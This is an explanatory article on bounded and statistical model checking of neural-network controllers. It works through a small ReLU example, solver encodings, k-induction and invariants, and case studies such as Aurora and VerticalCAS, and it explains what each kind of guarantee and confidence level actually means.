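# Bounded and statistical model checking of neural networks: how they work and what each guarantees

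## Two ways to check a neural network, and the questions they answer

Model checking is a family of methods for checking whether a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Researchers developed it in the 1980s for hardware and software designs. An engineer describes the design as a set of states with rules for moving between them, and a program searches for a way to reach a bad state. Neural networks are a newer subject for these methods and harder to check, because training sets the numbers inside a network and nobody can tell from those numbers what the network is meant to do. Testing on examples helps, but a network that answers a thousand of them correctly can still fail on the next input.

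Bounded model checking uses logic to search every behaviour of a system, from every starting point, up to a fixed number of steps. It either finds a concrete failure or proves that none exists within that limit. Statistical model checking runs the system many times at random and bounds how often it fails, at a stated confidence. Safety reports can describe the two results in similar terms, such as "we verified the controller", even though the statistical result does not rule out failure from every starting point.

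Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced bounded model checking in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999) to check designs too large for the usual technique, which stored sets of states in binary decision diagrams (BDDs) and tended to run out of memory beyond some hundreds of state variables. They checked only whether a failure of length k exists, by writing the question as a single formula and giving it to a solver. In 2002, *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, by Younes and Simmons, introduced the statistical method, which replaced the search with simulation and a hypothesis test and needed only the ability to generate sample runs of the system. Hérault, Lassaigne and colleagues connected the two methods in *Approximate Probabilistic Model Checking* (2004). They also looked only at runs of bounded length, but estimated the probability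 from random runs because an exact answer would require counting all the solutions of a formula like Biere's, which looked intractable. Work on neural networks came later. CAV, the main conference on computer-aided verification, gave its 2018 award for bounded model checking and its 2024 award for Reluplex, an algorithm that applied such verification to real-world deep networks. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of 217 papers on certification by Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, grouped bounded and statistical model checking under one heading, with a single neural-network study for each.

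### A network used once

A feed-forward network is a function that passes a list of numbers through a sequence of layers to produce another list. The networks that matter most here have two kinds of layer. A weighted-sum layer multiplies the previous layer's values by a matrix of weights and adds a constant to each result. A ReLU ("rectified linear unit") layer then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x) to each value, which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) gives a toy network with two inputs. For the input (1, 3), the weighted sums are (18, −3), the ReLUs turn these into (18, 0), and the output is 54.

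Each ReLU is either off (output zero) or on (output equal to input), so the network is a piecewise linear function whose pieces meet where a unit switches. We can therefore write the network exactly as a formula.

A property is a precise statement of what the network must do, usually of the form "if the input lies in this set, the output lies in that set". For the toy network, Amir and colleagues check the property that the output exceeds 5 for every input. The property is false because the input (0, −1) gives 0. An input that violates a property is called a counterexample.

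Verification tools search for counterexamples, so the user states the property in negated form, as a condition P on the input and a condition Q that describes the *unwanted* output. The tool checks whether any input x satisfies both P(x) and Q(N(x)), where N is the network. If no such x exists, the property holds. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the field's annual contest, which uses the same convention. A typical problem there takes a classifier of handwritten digits, one image, and a small radius r. The property is that the classifier's answer stays the same when every pixel changes by at most r, so the tool searches for an image within that range that the network classifies as a different digit.

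The classifier is easier to check in one respect, because it takes an image and outputs a label that is never fed back to it as input.

### A network used repeatedly

A controller's output does come back. Amir and colleagues work with Aurora, a network that sets how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its inputs are statistics on its own recent choices (how many packets went missing, how long the rest took), and its output raises, holds or lowers the sending rate. The new rate changes the traffic, and the changed traffic supplies the next statistics. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) puts such a loop in one line:

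x_{t+1} = f(x_t, π(x_t))

Here x_t is the state at step t, π is the network, and f represents everything outside the network, such as the traffic, the aircraft, or the robot's legs.

Checking the network alone does not settle whether the loop is safe. An output that would be disastrous in some state does no harm if the system never reaches that state, and only the loop determines which states it reaches. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call the two tasks open-loop and closed-loop verification, and report that closed-loop tools cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics of real autonomous systems. File formats lagged too. VNN-LIB, the common language for writing verification questions, at first assumed one network that runs once, so people who wanted to ask about several uses of the same network had to combine copies of it in one large file.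 The version that Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out in *VNN-LIB 2.0* lets them name each use separately.

A transition system describes the loop using a set of states, a subset I of starting states, and a relation that lists which state can follow which in one step. In Aurora's case, a state holds the last few batches of statistics, and a step adds the newest batch and drops the oldest. The neural network always produces the same output for a given state, but a state may have many possible successors because the internet is not deterministic. A run is a sequence of states that begins in I and follows the relation at every step. The horizon k is the number of steps the check covers. With k = 3, it covers the starting state and the three states after it.

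Properties of a loop usually have the form "no run reaches an unsafe state". For example, one of Aurora's properties is that the network does not lower the rate when conditions are excellent, with no lost packets and hardly any delay. A counterexample is a whole run that ends in the unwanted state. Other properties require that something good eventually happens, for instance that Aurora raises its rate at some point if excellent conditions last. Even three hundred steps without a rise do not refute this, because the rise could still come later. In their basic forms, both methods deal with properties that a run of fixed length can settle.

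### The running example

A system small enough to work through by hand makes the two methods easier to compare. Its state is a single number x, which starts somewhere in [0.8, 1.0]. At each step the new state is

x' = 0.5x + N(x)

and N is a network with one input, three ReLU units and one output:

N(x) = 20000·[ReLU(x − 0.2200) − 2ReLU(x − 0.2201) + ReLU(x − 0.2202)]

A state above 1 is unsafe. The horizon is 3 steps.

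N is zero everywhere except for a spike 0.0002 wide, between 0.2200 and 0.2202. Below 0.2200 all three units are off. At 0.2200 the first unit switches on, and N climbs steeply to 2 at 0.2201. The second unit then switches on with twice the weight and the opposite sign, so N falls at the same rate and returns to zero at 0.2202. Beyond that point all three units are on and cancel exactly. We can think of N as a controller that training left with an unintended flaw.

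In the example's transition system, the states are the real numbers, I = [0.8, 1.0], and each state has exactly one successor. The run that starts at 1.0, for instance, goes 1.0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125. Each starting point has one run, so there are infinitely many runs.

### From possible runs to probable ones

A transition system lists which transitions can happen, but not how often they happen. Statistical model checking requires that information as probabilities, which a Markov chain provides. In a Markov chain, each state has a probability for every possible successor, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a network steers a cart across a grid and the wheels slip on one move in ten, leaving the cart where it is. Each square then leads to the next one with probability 0.9 and back to itself with probability 0.1. The probability of a run is the product of its steps' probabilities, so the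 cart makes two moves in a row without slipping with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

The starting state also needs a probability. The input distribution, D, is the probability distribution from which test inputs or starting states are drawn. In the running example, D is uniform on [0.8, 1.0], so a start between 0.80 and 0.85 has probability one quarter. Everything after the random draw is deterministic, so D alone determines how probable each run is.

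Sometimes the model already has most of the probabilities that statistical model checking needs. A Markov decision process is a Markov chain except that, at some points, someone must choose an action before chance determines what happens next. If a trained network makes those choices, the process becomes a Markov chain. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes a method by Gros and colleagues that uses this idea, called "deep statistical model checking", in which the network picks each action and the checker simulates what follows.

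In other cases, nobody knows the probabilities. In the model of Akinwande and colleagues, a disturbance from a fixed set acts on the system at each step, but the model assigns no probabilities to the disturbances. A bounded check can use this model unchanged and require safety under every disturbance, whereas a statistical check needs the missing probabilities. Legay and Delahaye (2010) give "a big warning" in *Statistical Model Checking* that the technique does not work on models that mix chance with choices that have no assigned probabilities, because a simulator cannot determine which distribution to sample from. The user has to supply one, and the result is only as relevant as that choice.

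### The two guarantees

With these terms in place, the two guarantees are short enough to set side by side.

- Bounded: for every starting state in I, and every run of the system from that state, no violation occurs within k steps.
- Statistical: for runs drawn at random from D, the failure probability p (the chance that a run violates the property within k steps) is at most ε. The procedure that produces this statement errs with probability at most δ.

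For the running example, the bounded guarantee would be that the state stays at or below 1 for three steps from every start between 0.8 and 1.0. A statistical guarantee with ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 would be that a uniformly random start has at most a 1% chance of leading above 1. The procedure would have at most a 5% chance of wrongly reporting this.

The bounded guarantee is the stronger of the two where it is available. If it holds, and D produces only runs that the check covered, then the failure probability p is exactly zero. But a low p, or even p = 0, does not imply the bounded guarantee. With p = 0.01, a great many starting points can fail. With p = 0, an isolated one still can, because under a uniform distribution any single point, such as exactly 0.9, has probability zero.

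A counterexample from bounded model checking proves that the system can fail, but it doesn't show how often. Half of all starting states might lead to the same failure, or only one in a billion. Knowing the failure probability would help an engineer decide what to fix first.

Neither guarantee applies beyond the horizon. A system may fail on the fourth step even if a proof rules out failure in the first three or sampling finds none.

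### What the confidence is about

The confidence, 1 − δ, is easy to misread. A result of "p ≤ 0.01 with 95% confidence" does not imply that the network is safe with probability 95%.

The network and D are fixed, so p is a fixed but unknown number, which either is or is not at most 0.01. Only the sample varies. Hérault and colleagues make this clear when they define δ: "The probability is taken over the random choices of the algorithm." *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) explains this in terms of repeating the whole procedure many times on the same system, with fresh random runs each time. The procedure is sound if, in the long run, its statement is correct in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the repetitions, whatever the true p. A good average over all values of p is not enough, since the procedure may do badly at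 the value of p for the system being checked.

So δ limits the chance of a favourable report *given that the network is bad*. It does not limit the chance that the network is bad *given a favourable report*, which also depends on how common bad networks were to begin with, and the procedure does not measure that. If 990 of 1,000 candidate controllers fail too often and δ = 0.05, about 50 of the bad ones may pass. Even if all 10 good ones pass too, about 50 of the 60 controllers with a "95% confidence" certificate are bad. If instead 990 are good and 10 are bad, nearly every certificate is correct, even though the procedure and δ are the same.

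The slip is easy to make, and one of the founding papers contains it. Younes and Simmons correctly write in their text that they bound the probability of accepting a hypothesis given that the opposite is true. Half a page later, their formulas reverse the condition and bound the probability that the opposite is true given that the test accepted the hypothesis.

High confidence can also be mistaken for precision. In their experiments, Hérault and colleagues set δ to 10⁻¹⁰, which made a wrong answer almost impossible. But they set ε, which for them was the permitted error in the estimated probability, to 0.01. With these settings, if the estimated failure rate is zero, the true rate could still be one run in a hundred, and a smaller δ would not change that.

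## Bounded model checking: a proof for every run up to a fixed length

Bounded model checking needs no input distribution, because its proof covers every input in a set, however likely each one is. Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues (2021) explain in *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* why this suits controllers like Aurora. Engineers train such a network in an emulator and then run it on the real internet, where routes change and new traffic appears. The usual guarantees of machine learning require the same input distribution in training and in use. Aurora's inputs on the internet follow a different distribution from those in training, and nobody can write that distribution down.

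When the property fails, the check returns a run that violates it. In *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers*, Bessa, Abreu and colleagues (2014) checked a conventional controller (not a neural network) whose arithmetic could hold numbers only up to about 8. Their tool found five inputs, 6.0000, 5.9990, −5.9990, 6.0000 and 5.9995, that push the output to 12.1. All five lie within the permitted range of −6 to 6, and a simulation would reveal the overflow only if someone tried a sequence like this one. With a neural network, an engineer can add the failing run to the training data, or write a rule that overrides the network in that situation.

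The check can also be exact for ReLU networks. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) prove in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that their procedure raises no false alarms and misses no failure within the horizon. They aim it at "shallow bugs", which appear within a few steps of the start, because experience with bounded model checking suggests that many bugs are shallow.

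### One formula for all runs

Let I(x) mean that x is a starting state, T(x, x′) that the system can go from x to x′ in one step, and B(x) that x is a bad state. The whole check for horizon k is then one formula:

I(x₀) ∧ T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ (B(x₀) ∨ B(x₁) ∨ … ∨ B(xₖ))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". So the formula describes a run that begins in a starting state, follows the system's rules for k steps, and is in a bad state at some point. The states x₀ to xₖ are unknowns. For the running example with k = 2, the formula becomes

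0.8 ≤ x₀ ≤ 1.0 ∧ x₁ = 0.5x₀ + N(x₀) ∧ x₂ = 0.5x₁ + N(x₁) ∧ (x₀ > 1 ∨ x₁ > 1 ∨ x₂ > 1)

The network N appears twice, once for each step. Researchers call this copying "unrolling". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a formula mixing logic and arithmetic has a solution, then takes over. There are two possible verdicts:

- **Satisfiable:** some values of x₀ to xₖ make the formula true. These values are a run that reaches a bad state, so the solver has found a counterexample.
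- **Unsatisfiable:** no values make it true. No run from any starting state reaches a bad state within k steps, and the solver has proved the bounded guarantee.

The names can confuse newcomers, because "satisfiable" is the bad news: the formula describes a failure.

Many network verifiers can check only a single pass through one network. whiRL, a tool by Eliyahu and colleagues, therefore joins k copies of the network into a larger one whose inputs are k successive states, and expresses I and T as conditions on those inputs. *BernBRS* (2026) merges the copies differently, for controllers whose environment follows a linear rule at each step. Its merged network takes x₀ as input and returns xₖ, using extra neurons to carry the state forward from layer to layer. This network matches the loop exactly on the chosen input range, so a certificate for it covers the loop up to step k.

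T is the hardest part to write. Nobody has an exact rule for how the internet responds when Aurora changes its rate. In such cases, Eliyahu and colleagues write a T that includes every transition that can really happen and perhaps some that cannot. An "unsatisfiable" verdict is still a valid proof, because the search covered every real run up to the fixed length and found no failure. But a counterexample may be spurious, relying on a transition that cannot really happen, so someone has to check it against the real system.

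### The two cases of a ReLU

T contains the network, and a solver for linear arithmetic cannot take a ReLU as it stands. It can take the "off" and "on" cases separately, because each of them is linear. If z is a unit's input and y its output, then y = ReLU(z) means

(z ≤ 0 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ y = z)

If the solver picks one case for every ReLU in the unrolled formula and the rest of the system is linear, only linear equations and inequalities remain. Linear programming, a standard and fast technique, either solves them or shows that they have no solution. The difficulty is that a network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of cases, and k copies of it have up to 2ᵏⁿ.

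Akintunde and colleagues write the same two cases for a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. They give each ReLU a switch s, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and four inequalities:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u·s,  y ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

Here l and u are lower and upper bounds on z, which the tool computes in advance from the set of starting states. When s = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y to equal z. When s = 0, the first and third force y to equal 0. This encoding is exact, so the MILP has a solution if and only if the system has a failing run.

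### Searching the cases

The running example has three ReLUs, so at horizon 3 there are nine, with 2⁹ = 512 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. Simple bounds on the state rule out nearly all of these combinations.

At the first step, x₀ lies between 0.8 and 1.0, far above the points near 0.22 where the units switch. All three units are on and cancel, so N is zero and x₁ = 0.5x₀ lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The formula for horizon 1 is therefore unsatisfiable. The units are all on at the second step too, so x₂ lies between 0.2 and 0.25, and the formula for horizon 2 is also unsatisfiable.

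The third step is different, because the range from 0.2 to 0.25 contains the spike. Each of the three units might now be on or off, which leaves eight combinations. Four of these contradict themselves. For example, the second unit cannot be on while the first is off, since that would require x₂ to be above 0.2201 and at most 0.2200. The other four are:

| Units that are on | Range of x₂ | Range of x₃ | Can x₃ exceed 1? |
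|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 to 0.2200 | 0.10 to 0.11 | No |
| First | 0.2200 to 0.2201 | 0.11 to 2.11 | Yes |
| First and second | 0.2201 to 0.2202 | 0.11 to 2.11 | Yes |
| All three | 0.2202 to 0.2500 | 0.11 to 0.125 | No |

So the formula for horizon 3 is satisfiable. One solution puts x₂ at the tip of the spike, and the equations then determine the rest of the run: 0.8804, 0.4402, 0.2201, 2.11. Anyone can check this counterexample with a calculator. Every starting value between about 0.88018 and 0.88062 fails in the same way, and a solver may return any of them.

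Solvers differ in how they search the combinations. An SMT solver has two parts. One treats each condition, such as "the first unit is on", as a true-or-false variable and proposes a combination. The other checks whether that combination is arithmetically possible. If it isn't, the solver records the reason as a new rule and never again proposes a combination that breaks it. In the example, the rule "the second unit is not on while the first is off" eliminates two of the eight combinations, and a similar rule for the second and third units eliminates two more. In a large network, one such rule can eliminate millions.

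Branch-and-bound, the other common approach, first computes a limit on how bad the outcome could be. If the limit is below the danger level, the search is over. If not, it splits the problem into two parts and repeats the calculation on each. At the third step of the example, a crude calculation that treats the three units separately gives x₃ ≤ 1,196, because it combines worst cases that cannot occur together. This limit is too loose to rule out a violation, so the search splits on the first unit. With that unit off, x₂ is at most 0.22 and x₃ at most 0.11, so this half contains no violation. With it on, the limit is still too loose, and the search splits on the second unit. If the second unit is off, x₂ lies between 0.2200 and 0.2201, and trying the upper end produces the violation. As Akinwande and colleagues note, modern verifiers obtain tighter limits by passing linear bounds through the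 network, and so they need fewer splits.

The splitting can also be done in advance. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) convert a controller network into an equivalent decision tree. Each branching point tests whether one ReLU is on, or which of two outputs is larger, and the algorithm drops any branch that no input can reach. Each path ends in a fixed action. They then unroll the tree instead of the network, so the solver doesn't have to derive the same contradictions again at every step.

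### One pass or an endless loop

The word "bound" has two meanings in this field, and they lead to guarantees of very different strength.

Evaluating a feed-forward network once takes loops over its layers and neurons, each with a fixed number of iterations. If the checker's bound is at least that number for every loop, the check covers the whole run, and a proof up to the bound is complete for the chosen set of inputs. A proof is also complete when the formula contains one copy of the network, as in the digit classifier of the previous section.

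In *Incremental Bounded Model Checking of Artificial Neural Networks in CUDA*, Sena, Bessa and colleagues (2019) applied this to neural network code written in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming graphics processors. Their tool raises the bound one round at a time. At each bound, it searches for a violation, then checks whether any loop could run for another round. If it finds no violation and no loop could continue, the result holds for runs of any length.

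Their network had three layers and recognised vowels in images of 5 by 5 pixels. They checked whether the network gives every image within a given distance of a clean letter, such as "A", the same answer as the letter itself. The 14 experiments took between 1 and 63 hours each, about 19 on average, and produced 28 images that the network misclassified. Sena and colleagues report that a rival tool, DLV, had found misclassified images for 12-layer networks in between a few seconds and 20 minutes. They attribute their own tool's slowness to modelling each number bit by bit, as the processor stores it, whereas DLV used ideal real numbers. They replaced one of the network's functions with a lookup table, which can create false counterexamples, so they confirmed the images by running the network separately.

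A controller also runs in a loop with its environment. That loop can continue indefinitely, so a bounded proof leaves later steps unchecked. In the running example, the proof for horizon 2 is valid even though the system fails on the third step.

*Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues, 2015) describes one of the early attempts to check such a loop. The network balanced a pole on a moving cart by choosing a force every 20 milliseconds. Its units used exponential functions instead of ReLUs, and the equations for the pole's motion included cosines, so the problem could not be split into linear cases. The solver, iSAT3, instead narrowed the ranges of values that the variables could take. Besides finding a solution or proving that none existed, it could return a small region that might or might not contain one.

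A direct translation of the cart's physics needed over 400 constraints for each step. On a simple property about the states reachable from a given starting range, the solver took 2 seconds for one step, 95 for two and 660 for three, and it exceeded the 900-second limit for four. Scheibler and colleagues then built the physics and the network into the solver as single operations, so the search no longer had to handle hundreds of intermediate values. With that change, the solver handled 500 steps, or ten seconds of balancing, in 75 seconds. On a harder property, which required reasoning backwards from a set of states to the inputs that lead there, the solver got as far as 10 steps. They concluded that the method could still handle only short horizons and very basic properties.

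A faster solver would not remove the need for a bound. Akintunde and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every loop of a ReLU network and a piecewise linear environment, whether the loop eventually reaches a given set of states. Their proof builds a loop that imitates any given computer program and stores the program's memory in the digits of the state. The loop reaches the chosen set if and only if the program halts, and Turing showed that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. The question is decidable if the number of steps is fixed.

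Akintunde and colleagues' experiments show that a short horizon can be enough to find a failure. They tested VerticalCAS, a system of nine small networks that advises a pilot once a second whether to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The pilot can respond to most advice with any of three accelerations, so a check over k steps must cover up to 3ᵏ sequences. The other aircraft starts about 130 feet below, and the property requires the two to be more than 100 feet apart in height after k seconds. With the pilot's aircraft initially descending at 22.5 feet per second, the check for k = 3 took 1.7 seconds to find a counterexample. In it, the system advises a climb at every step and the pilot obeys, but the descent does not slow quickly enough, and the gap shrinks to 97.7 feet.

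With a slower descent of 19.5 feet per second, the tool proved the property for every k from 1 to 6. The running time rose from 0.6 seconds at k = 1 to 797 seconds at k = 6. But the scenario begins 25 seconds before the aircraft come together horizontally, so even the longest proof ends 19 seconds before that point.

### Beyond the horizon: induction and invariants

Some loops do have proofs that cover runs of any length. The simplest way to look for one is k-induction, which adds a second query to the bounded check. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, set out both queries for network controllers. The bounded check, or base case, must first show that no run from a starting state is bad within k steps. The induction step then looks for k + 1 good states in a row followed by a bad one:

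T(x₀, x₁) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ, xₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(x₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(xₖ) ∧ B(xₖ₊₁)

The symbol ¬ means "not". If this formula is also unsatisfiable, the system is safe in runs of any length. The base case shows that states 0 to k are good, and the induction step then shows that state k + 1 is good. Applying the induction step to states 1 to k + 1 shows that state k + 2 is good, and so on.

The induction step omits the condition I(x₀) because the sequence may begin anywhere in a run. This makes a failed step inconclusive. A solution is a sequence of good states that ends in a bad one, but the system may be unable to reach the first of those states. Raising k sometimes helps because a longer sequence of good states is harder to find.

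A small change to the running example shows how raising k can fail. If the system starts only between 0.9 and 1.0, it is always safe. The state halves to between 0.45 and 0.5, then to between 0.225 and 0.25, then to between 0.1125 and 0.125, which takes it past the spike. Induction with k = 0 does not prove this, because 0.2201 is a good state and its successor, 2.11, is bad. A larger k does not help either, because 0.8804 leads to 0.4402, which leads to 0.2201. Even 0.8804 has a good predecessor, a state near 0.22004 on the rising side of the spike. By repeating this cycle, a solver can build a sequence of good states of any length that leads to 2.11. The system can't reach these states from its new starting set, but the induction step does not exclude them, so it fails for every k.

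What the proof needs is a description of where the system can actually go. An invariant is a set J of states that satisfies three conditions:

- I(x) → J(x): every starting state is in J.
- J(x) ∧ T(x, x′) → J(x′): no step leads out of J.
- J(x) → ¬B(x): J contains no bad state.

Together they imply that the system never reaches a bad state, and a solver can check them with a single copy of the network, however long the runs are. In the changed example, J can be all x up to 0.125 plus the ranges 0.225 to 0.25, 0.45 to 0.5 and 0.9 to 1.0. N is zero throughout J, and halving a state in any of these ranges gives another state in J.

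Checking a proposed invariant is much easier than finding one. Amir and colleagues point out that no algorithm finds useful invariants in general. Much recent work on controllers searches for a barrier certificate, which is an invariant in the form of a function. The function is negative on the starting states and positive on the bad ones, and no step takes it from negative to positive. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, presents such certificates as the way to avoid the errors that grow with every step when tools follow sets of states forward in time. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes training the certificate as a second neural network alongside the controller. A verifier searches for states where the certificate breaks its conditions, and these states are added to the training data.

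### Three controllers under test

The most detailed use of these techniques on existing network controllers comes from two versions of whiRL. whiRL 1.0 performed only bounded checks, so it could find failures but could not prove that long runs were free of them. Amir and colleagues added k-induction and a search for invariants in whiRL 2.0, which starts with a small k and alternates between a bounded check and an induction query. If the bounded check finds a counterexample, the property is false. If the induction query is unsatisfiable, the property is true. Otherwise the tool increases k by one and tries again, until it runs out of time.

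They tested three controllers, all small: Aurora; Pensieve, which chooses the resolution of the next piece of a streamed video; and DeepRM, which assigns waiting jobs to the processors and memory of a computer cluster. Aurora's network has 30 inputs and 48 ReLUs in a single hidden layer. On a six-core desktop computer, whiRL 2.0 proved these properties:

| System | Property | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
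| Aurora | If conditions stay excellent, the sending rate eventually rises | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | If conditions stay poor, the sending rate eventually falls | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
| Pensieve | In poor conditions, the resolution comes down before the download ends | 1 | About 20 minutes |
| DeepRM | With identical jobs waiting, the network prefers starting job 2 to waiting | One decision | A few seconds |

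The two Aurora properties require that something good eventually happens, which no bounded search can prove directly. whiRL 1.0 could only look for a run that returns to an earlier state without a good state in between, since the system could then repeat that loop for ever. whiRL 2.0 proves something stronger than the property itself. It looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good:

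T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

G(x) means that x is good, and k is the number of states, not steps. If the formula is unsatisfiable, every stretch of k states contains a good one. For excellent conditions, k = 2 was enough, so Aurora never makes two decisions in a row without raising its rate. For poor conditions, the proof needed five copies of the network.

Aurora can still make a single bad decision. whiRL 1.0 had shown that it can lower its rate when conditions are excellent, and whiRL 2.0 then found a limit that this cut never reaches. It did so within seconds, using a binary search over possible sizes with one verification query for each size it tried. Amir and colleagues call this limit an invariant, although it applies to a single decision rather than a whole run. Yang and colleagues later used the same idea in training. Their tool searches for the strictest version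 of a property that the current network satisfies, and the training procedure sets penalties based on how far that version is from the required one.

Amir and colleagues used a similar search to look for the level of congestion above which Aurora always slows down. They ran it on several copies of Aurora, which they had trained on the same data until each earned about the same average reward. Despite their similar rewards, the copies failed in different circumstances. In some, failures depended on the ratio between the highest and lowest congestion readings in the recent history, while in others they depended on the readings themselves.

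For Pensieve, whiRL 1.0 had found a counterexample to the property that the resolution should go up in excellent conditions, but could neither prove nor refute the matching property for poor conditions. The whiRL 2.0 proof for poor conditions assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. The formal statement in the paper's appendix is narrower, because it gives all eight recent downloads the same duration and covers only durations in steps of a tenth of a second. It also requires only that the highest resolution is not the network's first choice, which is weaker than the property as stated in English. A bounded check covers every input in a set the user chooses, and a short summary of the result can overstate how large that set is.

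The refutations also call for some caution, as Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge, because they adapted the three systems to suit the verifier and some of the original systems include rules that override the network when it makes an obviously poor choice.

A proof can show how general a counterexample is, as it did for DeepRM. When the cluster has no free resources, the sensible decision is to wait. whiRL 1.0 had found states in which DeepRM does not rate waiting highest, but these could have been rare exceptions. Amir and colleagues then removed the condition on free resources from the query and proved that whenever the queued jobs are identical, the network rates starting job 2 above waiting, however busy the cluster is. DeepRM therefore makes the wrong choice every time the cluster is full and the queued jobs are identical.

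## Statistical model checking: a failure rate estimated from sampled runs

The proofs in the previous section require solving a formula that contains the network, which can take hours even for a small network. Statistical model checking doesn't require such a formula. An engineer runs the network in a simulator many times, counts the runs that violate the property, and uses the count to draw a conclusion about the failure probability p. The simulator only has to call the network, so the network's size and type affect only how long each call takes.

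Sometimes people outside the company that built a neural network can only call it. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes telecoms operators that buy control software for their radio networks from several vendors. To protect their intellectual property, vendors may deliver a controller as a sealed program or an online service. The operator cannot see the weights, so it cannot encode them, but it can send the controller a state and record the action it returns. Sampling also helps when the weights are available but a proof would need more than the weights. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (2026) gives a statistical certificate for a controller built on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The certificate requires neither an invariant nor a bound on the error in the network's actions.

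Statistical model checking also needs little memory. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) describes an exact method for probabilistic systems. The tool COOL-MC queries the network for its action in every reachable state and builds the whole Markov chain, from which the model checker Storm computes the probability, up to a small numerical error. But the chain has to fit in memory, and the number of states multiplies with every variable in the model. A simulator keeps only the current state and a running count, so its memory use stays constant however many states there are. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that simulation easily handles models with billions of states.

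Statistical model checking also measures how often a network fails, rather than only reporting it as "not verified". In *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026) tested four controllers for a four-rotor drone, all trained with variants of one standard method. All four exceeded the limit of 1% violations, with rates of 5.26%, 8.58%, 14.60% and 47.62%. One counterexample per controller would not have revealed these differences. The highest rate came from a variant with safety limits built into its training. The same variant had the lowest rate of the four, 2.55%, on the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart.

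Accuracy on a test set, the usual measure of a trained network, can miss such failures. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives an example from Frozen Lake, a game in which a player crosses a grid of ice with holes. Suppose a network agrees with an expert in every square but one, where it steps into a hole. Its accuracy is almost perfect, but it may lose most of its games if that square lies on the usual route. In sampled runs, each state counts as often as the network visits it.

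### From a network to a Markov chain

The user first specifies what is random, using a model of the environment that assigns a probability to each chance event and an input distribution D over starting states. A computer must be able to run this model. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* points out that the method requires an explicit model of the task, even though it can treat the network as a black box.

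The environment is often a Markov decision process, which becomes a Markov chain once the network π makes every choice. If action a leads from state s to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

P(s, π(s), s′)

The simulator can sample runs without building the whole chain. At each step, it passes the current state to the network, receives an action, and draws the next state at random from the probabilities for that action. The network may return an action that the model does not allow in that state. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), who introduced this use of a network in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, send such a run to an extra state that it can never leave, to record that the network has stalled. They chose this over using the network's highest-ranked permitted action, which would have hidden a weakness they wanted to measure.

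The simulator can mark a run as a pass or a failure only once the run has shown whether the property holds, so sampled runs usually have a horizon too. A car that drives in circles forever neither crashes nor reaches its goal, so the simulator has to stop the run and count it as a pass or a failure. D'Argenio and colleagues avoid a fixed horizon by restricting themselves to models in which every run eventually ends with probability 1. Without that restriction, they would need further checks that use more than constant memory.

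After n runs, the user has a count K of failures. If the runs are independent and all drawn in the same way, K follows the binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n runs fail. The only unknown on the right is p, so the observed number of failures makes some values of p plausible and others very unlikely. To keep the runs independent, GS and colleagues reset the simulator before every run and draw a new starting state and new noise.

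In the running example, the starting points that fail, between about 0.88018 and 0.88062, make up 0.22% of the starting range. So p is about 0.0022, and 10,000 runs would produce about 22 failures. Each failure is a counterexample, as valid as one from a solver. The person running the simulation doesn't need to know about ReLUs or the spike.

### Estimating a rate or testing a limit

The count can be used to estimate p or to test whether p is below a given limit. The estimate is K/n with an interval around it, and the test gives a yes or no.

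When GS and colleagues tested a controller for a simulated car, it failed in 460 of 10,000 runs, or 4.6%. This was below the 5% limit, but the controller did not pass because GS and colleagues require the *upper bound* on p to be below the limit, and the upper bound was 5.1%. The measured rate suggests that the true rate is probably below 5%, but 10,000 runs were not enough to establish this at the required confidence. Of the 12 controllers they tested without added noise, two passed.

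The running example would correctly pass a test with a limit of 1%, because its failure probability is 0.22%. The bounded check in the previous section was also correct to find the same system unsafe, because a failing run is possible.

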